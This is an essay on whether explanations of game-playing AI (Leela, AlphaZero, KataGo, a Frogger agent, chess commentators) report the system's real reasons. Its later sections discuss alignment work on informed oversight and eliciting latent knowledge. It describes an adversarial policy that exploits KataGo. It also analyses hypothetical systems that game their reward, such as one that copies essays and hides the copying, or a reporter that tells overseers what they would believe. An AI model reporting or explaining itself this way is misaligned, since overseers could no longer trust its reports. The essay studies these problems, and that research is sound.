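Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles. They threw out those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for them, and kept the remaining puzzles that Leela solved, about 22,500. For each puzzle they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they ran Leela on the original position again, replacing the activation at one square and one layer with the activation from the altered position.

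They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct first move. At layer 10, replacing the activation at the third move's destination lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, averaged 0.55.

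They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting one number in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect.

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, which predicted the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe had 15% accuracy on a network with random weights. The probe's accuracy alone would be open to the same doubts as the AlphaZero probes. Together with the interventions, it is good evidence that the network represents the rook move and that this representation affects the choice of the knight move. This evidence covers only difficult puzzles that Leela gets right, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim to know the exact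 algorithm or whether the network compares different lines.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied alternative lines using 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two good first moves a probability of about half. Replacing the activation at the third move's destination square in one line often made the network more likely to begin the other line, as we would expect if it compares continuations. Cruz also found effects from the fifth and seventh moves, but these were weaker and depended heavily on the type of position.

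Probes could find information about the opponent's replies, but when a reply landed on a different square from the other moves, replacing the activation there had no significant direct effect. We therefore have better evidence that Leela plays the knight move because of the rook move than that it does so because it expects the pawn to capture. Cruz points out that replacing one activation at a time can miss effects spread over several parts of the network. He also acknowledges that all of this could be sophisticated pattern matching and not true planning.

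### The right move, computed and not played

An intervention can show that a network uses a computation without showing that this computation determines the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied Leela with the logit lens, which feeds the activation from a middle layer almost directly into the network's output stage to get a preferred move at every depth. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 in which a middle layer preferred the winning move but the full network played a different one. They call the second group forgotten puzzles.

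When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles, Leela's look-ahead worked much as it did on the solved ones. The third move's destination still mattered, and so did the single number in the attention head. A probe could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% for solved puzzles. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output also rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move it chose. These results count against saying that Leela missed the winning move, as a commentator would. That description is plausible because most of these puzzles involve a sacrifice, and people do miss sacrifices.

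To find out what had overridden the winning move, they compared the kinds of moves that different layers favoured. For each layer they calculated

Δc = Σ π(m) · Δc(m)

where π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and Δc(m) is the change the move makes to a Stockfish concept. If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 30% to a move that worsens it by 20, its score for king safety is 7 − 6 = +1. Early and middle layers favoured attack, while later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king or reduced the opponent's threats.

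Sandmann and colleagues then pushed the activations at a late layer in a direction that lowered the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. The network now solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Pushes in random directions helped much less.

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that a learned preference for safe play is a primary cause of the override. An intervention supports this human-style description, so it is much better supported than "Leela missed it". But the intervention may do more than remove an override. It also produced solutions to 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, possibly because it favours attacks and the winning move in a puzzle is often an attack. Sandmann and colleagues say they don't have a precise account of how the network implements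 the preference.

In these puzzles, look-ahead raised the probability of a move that the network didn't play. Like the bonus for a central knight, it affected the calculation but didn't determine the result. With enough search, the full program solves forgotten puzzles, so the same sentence about Leela's look-ahead could explain poorly what the network does alone but explain better what the whole program does.

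### Concepts without names

McGrath and colleagues looked only for ideas that people already had, while Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people might not have. They note that, in one sense, AlphaZero chose a line simply because each move in it had the highest estimated value. The same choice may have many conceptual explanations. For example, the line might make the pieces more active or avoid losing one.

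Their method compares the line that the search chose with worse lines that it considered. It looks for a list of numbers v such that, at each step t,

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

where z⁺ₜ is the activation t moves into the chosen line and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in a worse one. (The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.) Of all the lists that satisfy this, the method takes the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. Schut and colleagues treat the result as a concept, and other positions that satisfy the same inequalities serve as examples of it.

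The researchers checked whether each candidate concept was useful by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of it and testing that version on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could account for them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

Schut and colleagues tested 13 of the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its lines and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, but there was no comparison group of players who didn't study the lines. The researchers acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied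 in difficulty, and that studying the lines may just have prompted the players to look for odd moves.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, inviting Black to attack it with a pawn on h6, and then retreated it to e3. The apparently wasted move matters a few moves later, when AlphaZero gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better if the pawn is on h6 and lost if it isn't. "The bishop provokes a weakness" is therefore an excellent justification, and it summarises a line from AlphaZero's own search.

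We still can't tell from this what v represents. Schut and colleagues say that it may not be clear what this position has in common with the others that illustrate the same concept, and that naming such concepts tends to oversimplify them. The grandmasters learned to choose AlphaZero's moves more often, but they could do that while giving themselves quite different reasons, so their scores don't show what v represents either.

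### The groups that KataGo lost

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying the last empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it. Good players judge this constantly, and people naturally say that the Go program KataGo sees which groups are alive. It rescues groups in danger, leaves safe ones alone and beats professionals. On Dennett's view, a description that predicts so much with so little effort has a good claim to be true.

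KataGo has an output that predicts which player will own each point on the board. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) explains that this output only helps the network learn faster, and that KataGo doesn't use it to choose moves. A map of the output can still look like a picture of what the program sees.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program only to beat KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring, and it did this in game after game.

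The attacker won 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo stronger than the best human players, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it can't have been winning by playing better Go. Human experts have learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo computes something that agrees with "this group is alive" in nearly all ordinary games but can disagree when the group forms a ring. For example, suppose a network estimates a group's safety by passing a running total from stone to stone and adding the empty points next to each one. Along a chain with two ends, the total is roughly right. Around a ring, the total returns to its starting point and the network counts the same empty points again, so a group that is about to die looks safe. KataGo's actual mistake may be quite different,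 because the lost games show that the description is wrong without showing what the network computes.

Before the attack, someone could have tested the description on a million ordinary games, or many more, and found almost nothing wrong with it. Wang and colleagues found the failures by training a program to search for positions in which KataGo would go wrong. A person who had only watched KataGo play would have had little reason to imagine these failures.

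KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65% of games against the version from December 2023 when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. The developer then added positions from this attack too. Another attacker, which used bigger, oblong rings, won 56% of games against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The lower win rate suggests that the extra training made the attack harder. But someone who had changed the description to "it sees which groups are alive, now including rings" would still have been wrong about groups that a person can handle easily.

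## Game-playing agents trained to explain themselves as a player would

The human-style descriptions of KataGo and Leela came from people who watched the programs play. Researchers have also trained neural networks to write such descriptions, so that a game-playing program seems to give its own reasons. One well-documented example is an agent (a program that chooses a series of actions) that plays Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog must cross a busy road and then jump between logs to cross a river.

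Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) observed in *Rationalization* that people don't always know the reasons for their own behaviour and may come up with something plausible when pressed. Other people still accept these answers as some insight into what they were thinking. The researchers wanted machines to give explanations of this kind. They defined AI rationalization as producing "an explanation for agent behavior as if a human had performed the behavior". They wrote that the explanation need not accurately reflect how the agent decided, but they expected it to be quick and easy for non-experts to follow.

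Two years later, in *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) dropped the word "rationalization", partly because it can suggest making excuses. They called their explanations rationales instead, meaning that each one justifies an action in terms of how a person would think about it. A rationale is therefore a human-style description. They never claimed that rationales report the agent's computation, but their studies show that people can rate an explanation highly even when it was written without any access to that computation.

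### What the Frogger explainer receives

For the 2019 version, 60 people played Frogger online. After each action, the game paused for ten seconds and switched on the player's microphone. The player explained the move aloud, software transcribed the explanation, and the player could correct the text. This produced more than 2,000 explanations, each paired with a board and an action.

They then trained an encoder-decoder network, a design common in machine translation at the time. The encoder reads a row of symbols for the objects on the board, followed by the frog's position, latest action and remaining lives. The decoder writes a sentence one word at a time. Training adjusts the weights to make the player's actual words more likely.

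The agent itself can learn by a separate method called Q-learning. It keeps a table of numbers, Q(x, a), which estimate how much future reward it will get by taking action a in situation x. It then picks the action with the highest number. If d is the action it picks and e is the explanation, then:

d = the action a with the highest Q(x, a)

e = t(x, d)

Here t is the translation network. It receives the board and the action, but not the Q-values or anything else the agent calculated in choosing that action. The 2017 network also received the board after the move, which shows what the move did but not why the agent chose it.

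Suppose two agents move right from the same position, with a car in front of the frog. The first has learned a low value for moving forward into a car. The second moves right on every third turn, whatever is on the road. The network writes the same sentence for both, perhaps that it needed to get out of the way of the car in front. If we remove the car and run the agents again, the first moves forward and the second still moves right. So the sentence gave the actual reason only for the first agent's move.

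In the Frogger system, the network translates the board and other game information into English, not the activations or values that produced the agent's choice. Ehsan told Communications of the ACM that the network translates the agent's "internal state", a term that can obscure this distinction. In the same article, the computer scientist Joyce Chai said that the rationales justify the agent's actions and do not attempt to explain its underlying decision process.

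Many of the explanations may still be right. An agent that has learned to stay alive probably moves out of the way because of the cars, as a person does. Deleting a car and running the agent again would be an easy way to check, but neither study included such a test.

### What the spectators rated

In 2017, Ehsan and colleagues had only 225 explanations from 12 players, so they wrote a set of rules that produced similar sentences and trained the network on those. They counted an explanation as accurate if it matched the rule behind the test sentence, so accuracy measured agreement with what the players would have said. The network scored between 69% and 80% on three maps, while always using the most common rule scored at most 20%.

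The researchers also showed 53 people videos of three robots that acted identically in a disguised version of Frogger. One gave rationalizations, one announced its actions ("I will move right") and one displayed utility values. People ranked the robots by how satisfying they found what each one expressed. The rationalizing robot got the most first places and the numerical robot the most last places, and the differences between the three were all statistically significant. If the agent used the displayed values to choose its actions, people were least satisfied with the only display that contained its actual reason. This is understandable, since a spectator can't learn much from a few bare numbers. But one participant said that the rationalizing robot's explanations let them "get into" its mind.

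The 2019 study had 128 participants in two groups. Each participant watched five videos, each showing one move with three explanations: the network's, one chosen at random from players' explanations of any move in the collection, and one that three researchers had picked as the best human explanation of that move. Participants rated each explanation on four five-point scales, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", for whether it gave them confidence in the character's ability, looked human-made, adequately justified the action and helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

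The network's explanations scored significantly higher than the random ones on all four scales, and significantly lower than the best human ones. The random explanations also came from people, so participants were clearly judging whether the words fitted the situation. But the moves in the videos were made by human players, and the researchers fed them to the network to get its explanations. The agent had therefore made no decisions, even when participants agreed that an explanation helped them understand why it had acted.

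According to Ehsan and colleagues, participants' comments show that some of them in effect judged explanations by whether they would have given the same reasons, and rated explanations as more understandable when they would have. Herman wanted designers to write this effect down as an explicit penalty.

A second group of 65 people compared explanations from two versions of the network. The "focused-view" version received only a 7 × 7 window around the frog, because the researchers had found that a Q-learning agent could play well with such a limited window. The "complete-view" version received the whole board. For confidence in the agent, 48 people preferred the complete-view explanations and 15 the focused-view ones. People also preferred the complete-view explanations by 46 to 17 when they imagined a robot that had made a mistake, and by 45 to 18 when they imagined one that had done something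 unexpected.

An agent that plays from the small window can't respond to a log on the far side of the river. The complete-view network can generate explanations that give that log as a reason. People preferred its explanations largely because they seemed to show more planning. One participant trusted the complete-view agent more because "it thinks about future steps". The moves in the videos were the same, so the difference he noticed was between the two explainers.

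### Chess commentary and its scores

Programs that comment on chess also learn mainly from what players write. Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games*, collected about 298,000 comments from a forum where players annotate games. The researchers left out the roughly 31% of comments that gave a plan or a rationale for a move, because these varied too much for a network to learn. They kept descriptions of moves, judgments of their quality and comparisons with other moves.

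Their network received the move, the threats around the moved piece and Stockfish's scores for the position before and after. They measured how many short runs of words its comments shared with the players' comments, and asked people whether each comment was correct for the move. The raters judged 64.8% of the comments from one version of the network correct, and 70.4% of those the players had written. The ratings did not cover how Stockfish had calculated its scores. The moves came from the forum's games, not from Stockfish.

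Later systems connected the chess engine more closely to the commentary. *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine* (Zang, Yu and Wan, 2019) trained a neural engine together with the networks that wrote the comments, and included comments about plans. *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (Lee, Wu and colleagues, 2022) paired a language model with a separate engine and used 373,919 forum comments.

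Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, used the activations of a version of Leela directly. For concepts such as king safety, they trained probes on the last layer before the network's outputs, using positions that Stockfish 8 had scored very high or very low on that concept. Each probe gives a list of numbers v. When a move changes the activation from z to z′, the change in the concept is

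v · z′ − v · z

GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, received the concepts that changed most and the engine's evaluation of the move, then wrote the comment.

This lets information from inside a chess network reach the explanation, but it doesn't identify why the network would prefer the move. Suppose five moves would make the king equally safe, but four of them lose a pawn. King safety may be the concept that changes most after the fifth move, and so top the list, even though it can't explain why the engine prefers that move to the other four. As with the AlphaZero probes, a concept that can be read from an activation may play no part in the choice. The moves in the test also came from the forum again, so Leela might not have played them.

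Five experienced players rated comments on 50 moves for correctness, relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. Kim and colleagues also built an automatic score for the last four, in which a language model rates each comment from 1 to 5. For relevance and completeness, the model also gets the engine's evaluation as a hint. The final score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, so an even split between 4 and 5 produces a score of 4.5. The table shows some of the results, which Kim and colleagues rescaled to between 0 and 1.

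| Comments written by | Correctness (people) | Relevance (people) | Relevance (automatic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum players | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o with engine and concepts | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

The automatic score for relevance was far higher for GPT-4o's unaided comments than for the players' comments, although people found GPT-4o's slightly less relevant and much less often correct. The automatic scoring did not measure correctness. Kim and colleagues still found that it matched people's ratings better than counting shared words did, and suggested using it in training in place of a human evaluator. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes a commentary system that developers trained in much this way. A language model rated the commentary for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, and these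 ratings were both the reward during training and the main measure of success afterwards.

### True of the position, false of the engine

Other recent work does check whether the comments are accurate. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) breaks a comment into separate claims and has a language model verify them using Stockfish and other chess tools. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) uses a similar language-model judge and, before training, also discards human comments that contradict an engine's evaluation.

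These checks are useful because they catch errors such as a mention of a piece that isn't on the board. But they test only whether an explanation is true of the position, and an explanation can pass without giving the engine's actual reason for the move.

Suppose a chess engine searches only one reply ahead. It scores move A at +0.3 and move B at −1.0, because Black can answer B by taking a pawn, so it plays A. A deeper search would show that White wins the pawn back after B and gets a better position. A judge with Stockfish would accept the explanation that the engine played A because A centralises the knight, since the move does do that, but would reject the explanation that B loses a pawn, even though that is why the engine played A.

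The fact-checker therefore penalises an accurate report whenever the computation behind the move was mistaken, which is when a developer would most want an accurate one. Filtering the training comments can also remove people's accurate reports of mistaken reasoning. A player who writes "I thought this was winning" under a blunder may be reporting his reason accurately, but a filter that removes praise for blunders could remove the comment.

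Some researchers explicitly distinguish the reason for a move from a description of it. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) ask a language model what becomes true after a good move but not after a weaker one. The model is given four positions that followed each move and proposes a motif, such as "Black has a pawn on d6". The researchers test the motif on 24 new positions. Eight follow the good move, eight follow the weaker one, and eight come from lines that begin with the good move but later lose the advantage. The motif's score is its lowest accuracy on the three groups, so a motif that merely describes the board tends to score low because it fails on the last group.

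Press and Golubev state that the score measures how well the ideas separate favourable from unfavourable positions, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". Eight language models averaged 0.079 when simply asked for motifs, and 0.235 when they first built a library of motifs more common in winning positions than in losing ones and then picked from it. When fifteen titled players chose between pairs of explanations, they preferred the higher-scoring one 60.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 49.8% to 71.5%), so the evidence that the score matches expert taste is weak.

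*GameCommBench* (2026), a test for game commentary, is less careful about this. It asks for analysis that answers "Why was it played?" and supplies the position. From that, a commentator can usually give, at best, a reason for playing the move.

To score an explanation on whether it matches the engine's computation, researchers would have to intervene on that computation. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes a system on which they could try this. It connects a language model to the internal representations of a chess network, and the combined system writes an explanation and recommends a move. A researcher could alter the representation of a threat, then check whether the recommended move changes and whether the explanation changes to match.

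### What a player's own explanation is worth

All these systems learned, directly or indirectly, from people's explanations of chess or Frogger moves. If people can't report their own reasons accurately, those explanations are flawed before any network imitates them.

In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave expert chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was a famous pattern that took five moves, and the other was less familiar but took three. Players who found the famous pattern said they were looking for something quicker, but an eye tracker showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. In *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (2010), the same researchers describe this bias as unconscious and add that it also lets players respond quickly in familiar situations.

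The players may have been right about what they were trying to do, but their account of what they were doing was wrong, or at least incomplete. The effect also has limits. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, likewise found that the familiar move drew players' attention, but when that move was a blunder, all of the experts and most of the novices avoided it.

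The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made a much broader claim in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

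Nisbett and Wilson also described an experiment in which students assessed a job applicant. The experimenters varied details about her, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee. For most of the judgments, the students were wrong about how these details had influenced them. But their reports closely matched the guesses of other people, who had only been asked how such details would affect someone's judgment. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour using common beliefs about its causes. If so, a person explaining a choice is sometimes in the position of the Frogger network, which produces its explanations from the situation, the action and what people usually say.

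Critics raised good objections. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that experimenters find a cause by comparing groups, while each participant experiences only one condition and has nothing to compare it with. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and favoured the later ones as they compared them. "This pair seemed better" could then be an accurate report of the immediate reason, and the stockings' position would be an earlier cause.

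Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can say fairly reliably what they are thinking while they work on a task, but may have to infer the answer when asked afterwards why they did something. Ehsan and colleagues called their method a think-aloud protocol, but they asked players to explain each move just after making it, so their examples are closer to the less reliable, after-the-fact reports.

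The other famous evidence is choice blindness. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of these swaps. Some who missed a swap explained their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

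A reason like that can't have produced the original choice. But the participant may have been describing the photograph in his hand because an experimenter he trusted had told him it was the one he chose. Believing he had chosen it may also have made him like it more, so that his reason was sincere by the time he gave it. The stakes were also low. The experiment shows that people can give a fluent reason for a choice they didn't make, but not how often they do so when nobody has switched the photographs.

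We can therefore expect the training examples to vary in accuracy. "I moved back because a truck was coming" is probably accurate most of the time, while a grandmaster's account of how he found a sacrifice may be partly reconstruction. But even if every example were perfectly accurate, it would give the reasons of the person who moved. A network trained on these examples would still have no information about why an agent with a table of Q-values made the same move.

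### Learners and users

This may hardly matter to someone learning chess, who wants to know what is good about the move. The engine's actual reason may be a search that the learner could never repeat. In Das and Chernova's endgame experiment, the rationales that clearly helped included ideas that Stockfish's evaluation function didn't explicitly represent. Kim and colleagues found something similar when they gave GPT-4o 1,000 mate-in-one puzzles. It solved 56.4% on its own and 73.6% when told that a checkmate in one move existed, though the hint didn't include how an engine would find the move. Kim and colleagues did not test whether their commentaries help people, and acknowledge that this would need a study with novices.

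Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, report that ordinary language is a promising way to convey an engine's strategy to both people and language models. They also found that describing a strategy only in concepts has limits, and that evaluating it on more than the main line of play is important. A learner who knows only the expected line will not know how to respond when the opponent plays something else.

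Users who work with an agent have a different need, which is to know what it will do next. A human-style description can help with this too. Someone who reads that the frog waits for gaps in the traffic will predict most of its moves correctly, just as Dennett's chess player could count on the program to bring its queen out early. One participant in the 2019 Frogger study preferred the complete-view explanations because knowing the agent's plan in advance would let him catch mistakes before they happened. That would work if the agent had the plan that the explanation described. The study didn't test whether reading the explanations helped people predict the agent's moves.

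The risk is greatest after a failure. Another participant preferred the complete-view explanations because he could find the step that had led to the mistake and "fix a problem within that reasoning". If he reads that the frog jumped because it expected a log to arrive, he might try to improve how the agent predicts logs. But an agent with a table of Q-values may not predict logs. It may have jumped because one value in the table was badly estimated, which would never appear in the explanation. Ehsan and colleagues recommended supplementing rationales with other methods when someone needs a deeper or more technical explanation.

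## Why rewarding explanations cannot tell the two apart

The network that explained Frogger moves could not report the agent's reasons, because it never received them. A developer could fix that by giving an explainer everything the agent computed. But a separate obstacle would remain, because the people who reward its explanations would still see only the situation, the action and the text. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, have analysed this obstacle in detail. They mostly ask whether a system's answers will reflect the information it has about the world, so applying their results to a system's explanations of its own decisions takes some further argument.

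### Informed oversight

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, called the problem of finding out everything a system knows about how good its proposed action is "informed oversight". Arbital's *Informed oversight* uses U(y) for how good an action y really is and B(y) for the reward the overseer gives it. Pursuing the reward is the same as doing good work only if B(y) is a good estimate of U(y) given what the system knows. B(y) can be a poor estimate even if the overseer is more intelligent than the system, because the system may have worked something out while choosing y that the overseer hasn't.

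One of Arbital's examples is a Sudoku with many solutions. The system solves the whole puzzle but hands over only part of the grid. The overseer can find solutions too, but most of them won't match the part in front of him, so he can't tell whether it belongs to any solution. If the system explains its answer by showing the rest of the grid, the overseer can check it. In another example, the overseer wants pictures of cats with no hidden messages. Someone can prove that a picture contains a message by decoding it, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none. The loan program's refusal is more like the cat picture. An explanation could disclose that the postcode counted, but the overseer can't easily check an explanation that says it played no part.

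Even the Sudoku explanation is only a justification. The full grid shows that the partial one is good, whether or not the system found the partial grid by solving the full one. It might have copied the partial grid from a book and solved the rest later, when the overseer asked. This doesn't matter if the overseer only wants to know whether the action is good, which is all informed oversight requires, but he can't learn the operative reason from the full grid.

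Christiano raised the possibility of also rewarding the explanation, so that the system's reward would be the overseer's evaluation of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation is about the action. Saunders argues in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that when a good explanation makes the action look worse, the system will tend either to choose actions that it can explain well but that aren't necessarily good, or to choose actions that seem good and withhold the explanation.

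The difficulty shows up in an example with invented numbers, where a program writes essays and an overseer scores them. He gives 6 points to an original essay. He gives 9 to an essay copied from an obscure source if he doesn't know about the copying, and 2 if he does. The program also earns 1 point for informativeness if it explains the original essay, and 3 if it discloses the copying. The developer multiplies these informativeness points by a weight w.

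| What the program does | Reward | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an original essay and explains it | 6 + w | 7 | 9 |
| Copies an essay without disclosing it | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Copies an essay and discloses it | 2 + 3w | 5 | 11 |

No value of w makes the original essay the best choice. If w is below 7/3, the program does best by copying secretly, and if w is above 7/3, it does best by copying openly. A comment on the Arbital page makes the general point that if a system is rewarded for information and also picks the action, it will pick actions that leave it with a lot to disclose.

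Saunders proposed letting the overseer learn from the explanations. The overseer would score each essay before reading its explanation, using what he had learned from earlier ones, and would reward only information new to him. The first time the program copies an essay and discloses the copying, it earns 9 + 3w. After that the overseer knows what to look for, so another copied essay earns 2 points and its explanation earns nothing. The program then earns more by writing its own. It also has no incentive to save the trick for later, because training treats each essay separately.

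Saunders lists several drawbacks. The program earns a high reward for each type of explanation only once, so explaining becomes much harder to learn. The explanation has to help the overseer recognise similar cases, and some tricks may have no explanation that does this. The program may also learn a trick some time before it learns to explain it. Another problem is that an overseer who wants the program's actual reasons has to check them. He can look up the source of a copied essay, but a chess program could explain a move by citing a line it never searched, and that line could be both new to the overseer and sound.

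### Honest answers and predicted answers

In 2021 Christiano described what he called the naive training strategy, in which developers train a system to do a task and also to answer a wide range of questions, using only questions that people can answer reliably. If the system bought a company's shares because it expected a merger, Christiano would want it to tell him about the merger and about any long talks between executives from which it had inferred the merger. He wanted the system to tell him as much as it could about the world, but he wasn't asking it to explain why it had made a decision.

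Training might produce what Christiano called the intended policy, which answers honestly and as well as it can. Or it might produce the instrumental policy, which gives whatever answer will score well, for example by predicting what a person would say. The two policies give the same answers to questions that people can answer, but they may give different answers about a merger that nobody else has noticed. Christiano saw two reasons to expect the instrumental policy. It scores higher where people make predictable errors. Also, a system whose main task already involves predicting people can reuse that ability to answer questions, but it may have to learn from scratch how to put its own knowledge into words.

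*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies the problem through an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. A network called the predictor receives camera footage and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out the plan whose predicted footage looks best to people. A plan could leave a fake diamond in the vault or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow. This knowledge of the tampering is latent, meaning that the system has it but its developers can't observe it.

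The developers then add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do well in this training:

- The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into terms that people use. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point that contains the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault.
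- The human simulator takes only the footage and the plan, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show it still in place, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes.

The simulator scores higher whenever people give a wrong answer in the training data, because it copies the mistake. If the data contains no mistakes, the two reporters give the same answers and get the same score. Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious which reporter training would then find. They wanted a training method that would work in the worst case, so they rejected this one, which might find the simulator.

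They later described a variant of the simulator that is harder to detect. It also starts from only the footage and the plan, but reasons about them as well as it can instead of as a person would. A chess equivalent would be a commentator who always judges the position correctly without looking at what the engine calculated. Developers could not expose him by finding positions that people misjudge.

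### A thousand checked positions

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a program to explain a classical chess engine's moves in 1,000 positions. For each move, the program picks an explanation from a fixed list, which includes "the knight belongs in the centre" and "the alternative loses a pawn". Strong players have annotated every position, and the program earns one point each time its choice matches theirs.

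Training might produce a faithful explainer, which reads the record of the engine's search, works out which number, if different, would have changed the move, and reports it. It might instead produce an evaluation simulator, which looks at the position and the move and picks what a strong annotator would pick.

Suppose first that the annotators are always right, because they changed the numbers in the engine and ran it again. Both explainers then score 1,000. The developer can't fix this with a cleverer scoring rule, because any rule based only on the position, the move and the explanation will score them equally.

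The developer then uses the program on a new position that nobody has tested. The engine gives up a rook because a programmer mistyped a number in its evaluation function. The faithful explainer would point to that number, if the list allowed it. The simulator would attribute the move to an attack on the king, because a strong player who saw the sacrifice would probably assume there was one.

Suppose the annotators are wrong about 50 of the 1,000 positions. In each, the engine moved a knight to the centre to avoid losing a pawn, but the annotators skipped the tests and said the reason was the knight's central position. A program can learn to make the same mistake from the examples. The simulator scores 1,000 and the faithful explainer scores 950. Training can also move a faithful explainer gradually towards the simulator. An explainer that gives the annotators' answer in those 50 positions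 with probability q, and is faithful everywhere else, scores 950 + 50q on average, so every increase in q raises the reward.

Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the annotators make 50 unpredictable mistakes, the simulator's best guess in those positions is still the right answer, so the simulator also scores about 950. A large network could memorise the mistakes, but that wouldn't help it with new positions.

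| The annotators' answers | Faithful explainer | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 correct | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 wrong at random | 950 | about 950 |
| 50 wrong in a learnable way | 950 | 1,000 |

Some real evaluators are wrong in learnable ways. The fact-checkers for chess commentary, for example, reject accurate reports of an engine's mistaken reasons.

Free text makes the faithful explainer's task harder. There are many ways to write a correct explanation, and if the reward favours the annotators' wording, even a faithful explainer has to learn to predict how annotators write. It then needs much of what the simulator needs anyway.

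### The impossibility theorems

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved general results that correspond to the first and last rows of the table. They represent a system's environment as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The variables include facts about the world, the system's answer and its reward. Each question is about the value of a variable Y. If the developers can't observe Y, the reward can't depend on it directly, so it depends on E, the evaluator's best guess at Y. The system earns 1 if its answer matches E and 0 otherwise.

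An answer is truthful if it gives the real value of Y. It is honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the system's model of the world, given what the system observes. For example, if a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their wrong calls, his call is honest but not truthful.

The theorems concern systems that do as well as possible. Friedl and colleagues call a system robustly capable under a set of conditions if its answers earn the highest expected reward available in each of them. (Their term for a set of conditions is a set of distributions. In their weather example, reports from a hotter country would be a new distribution.)

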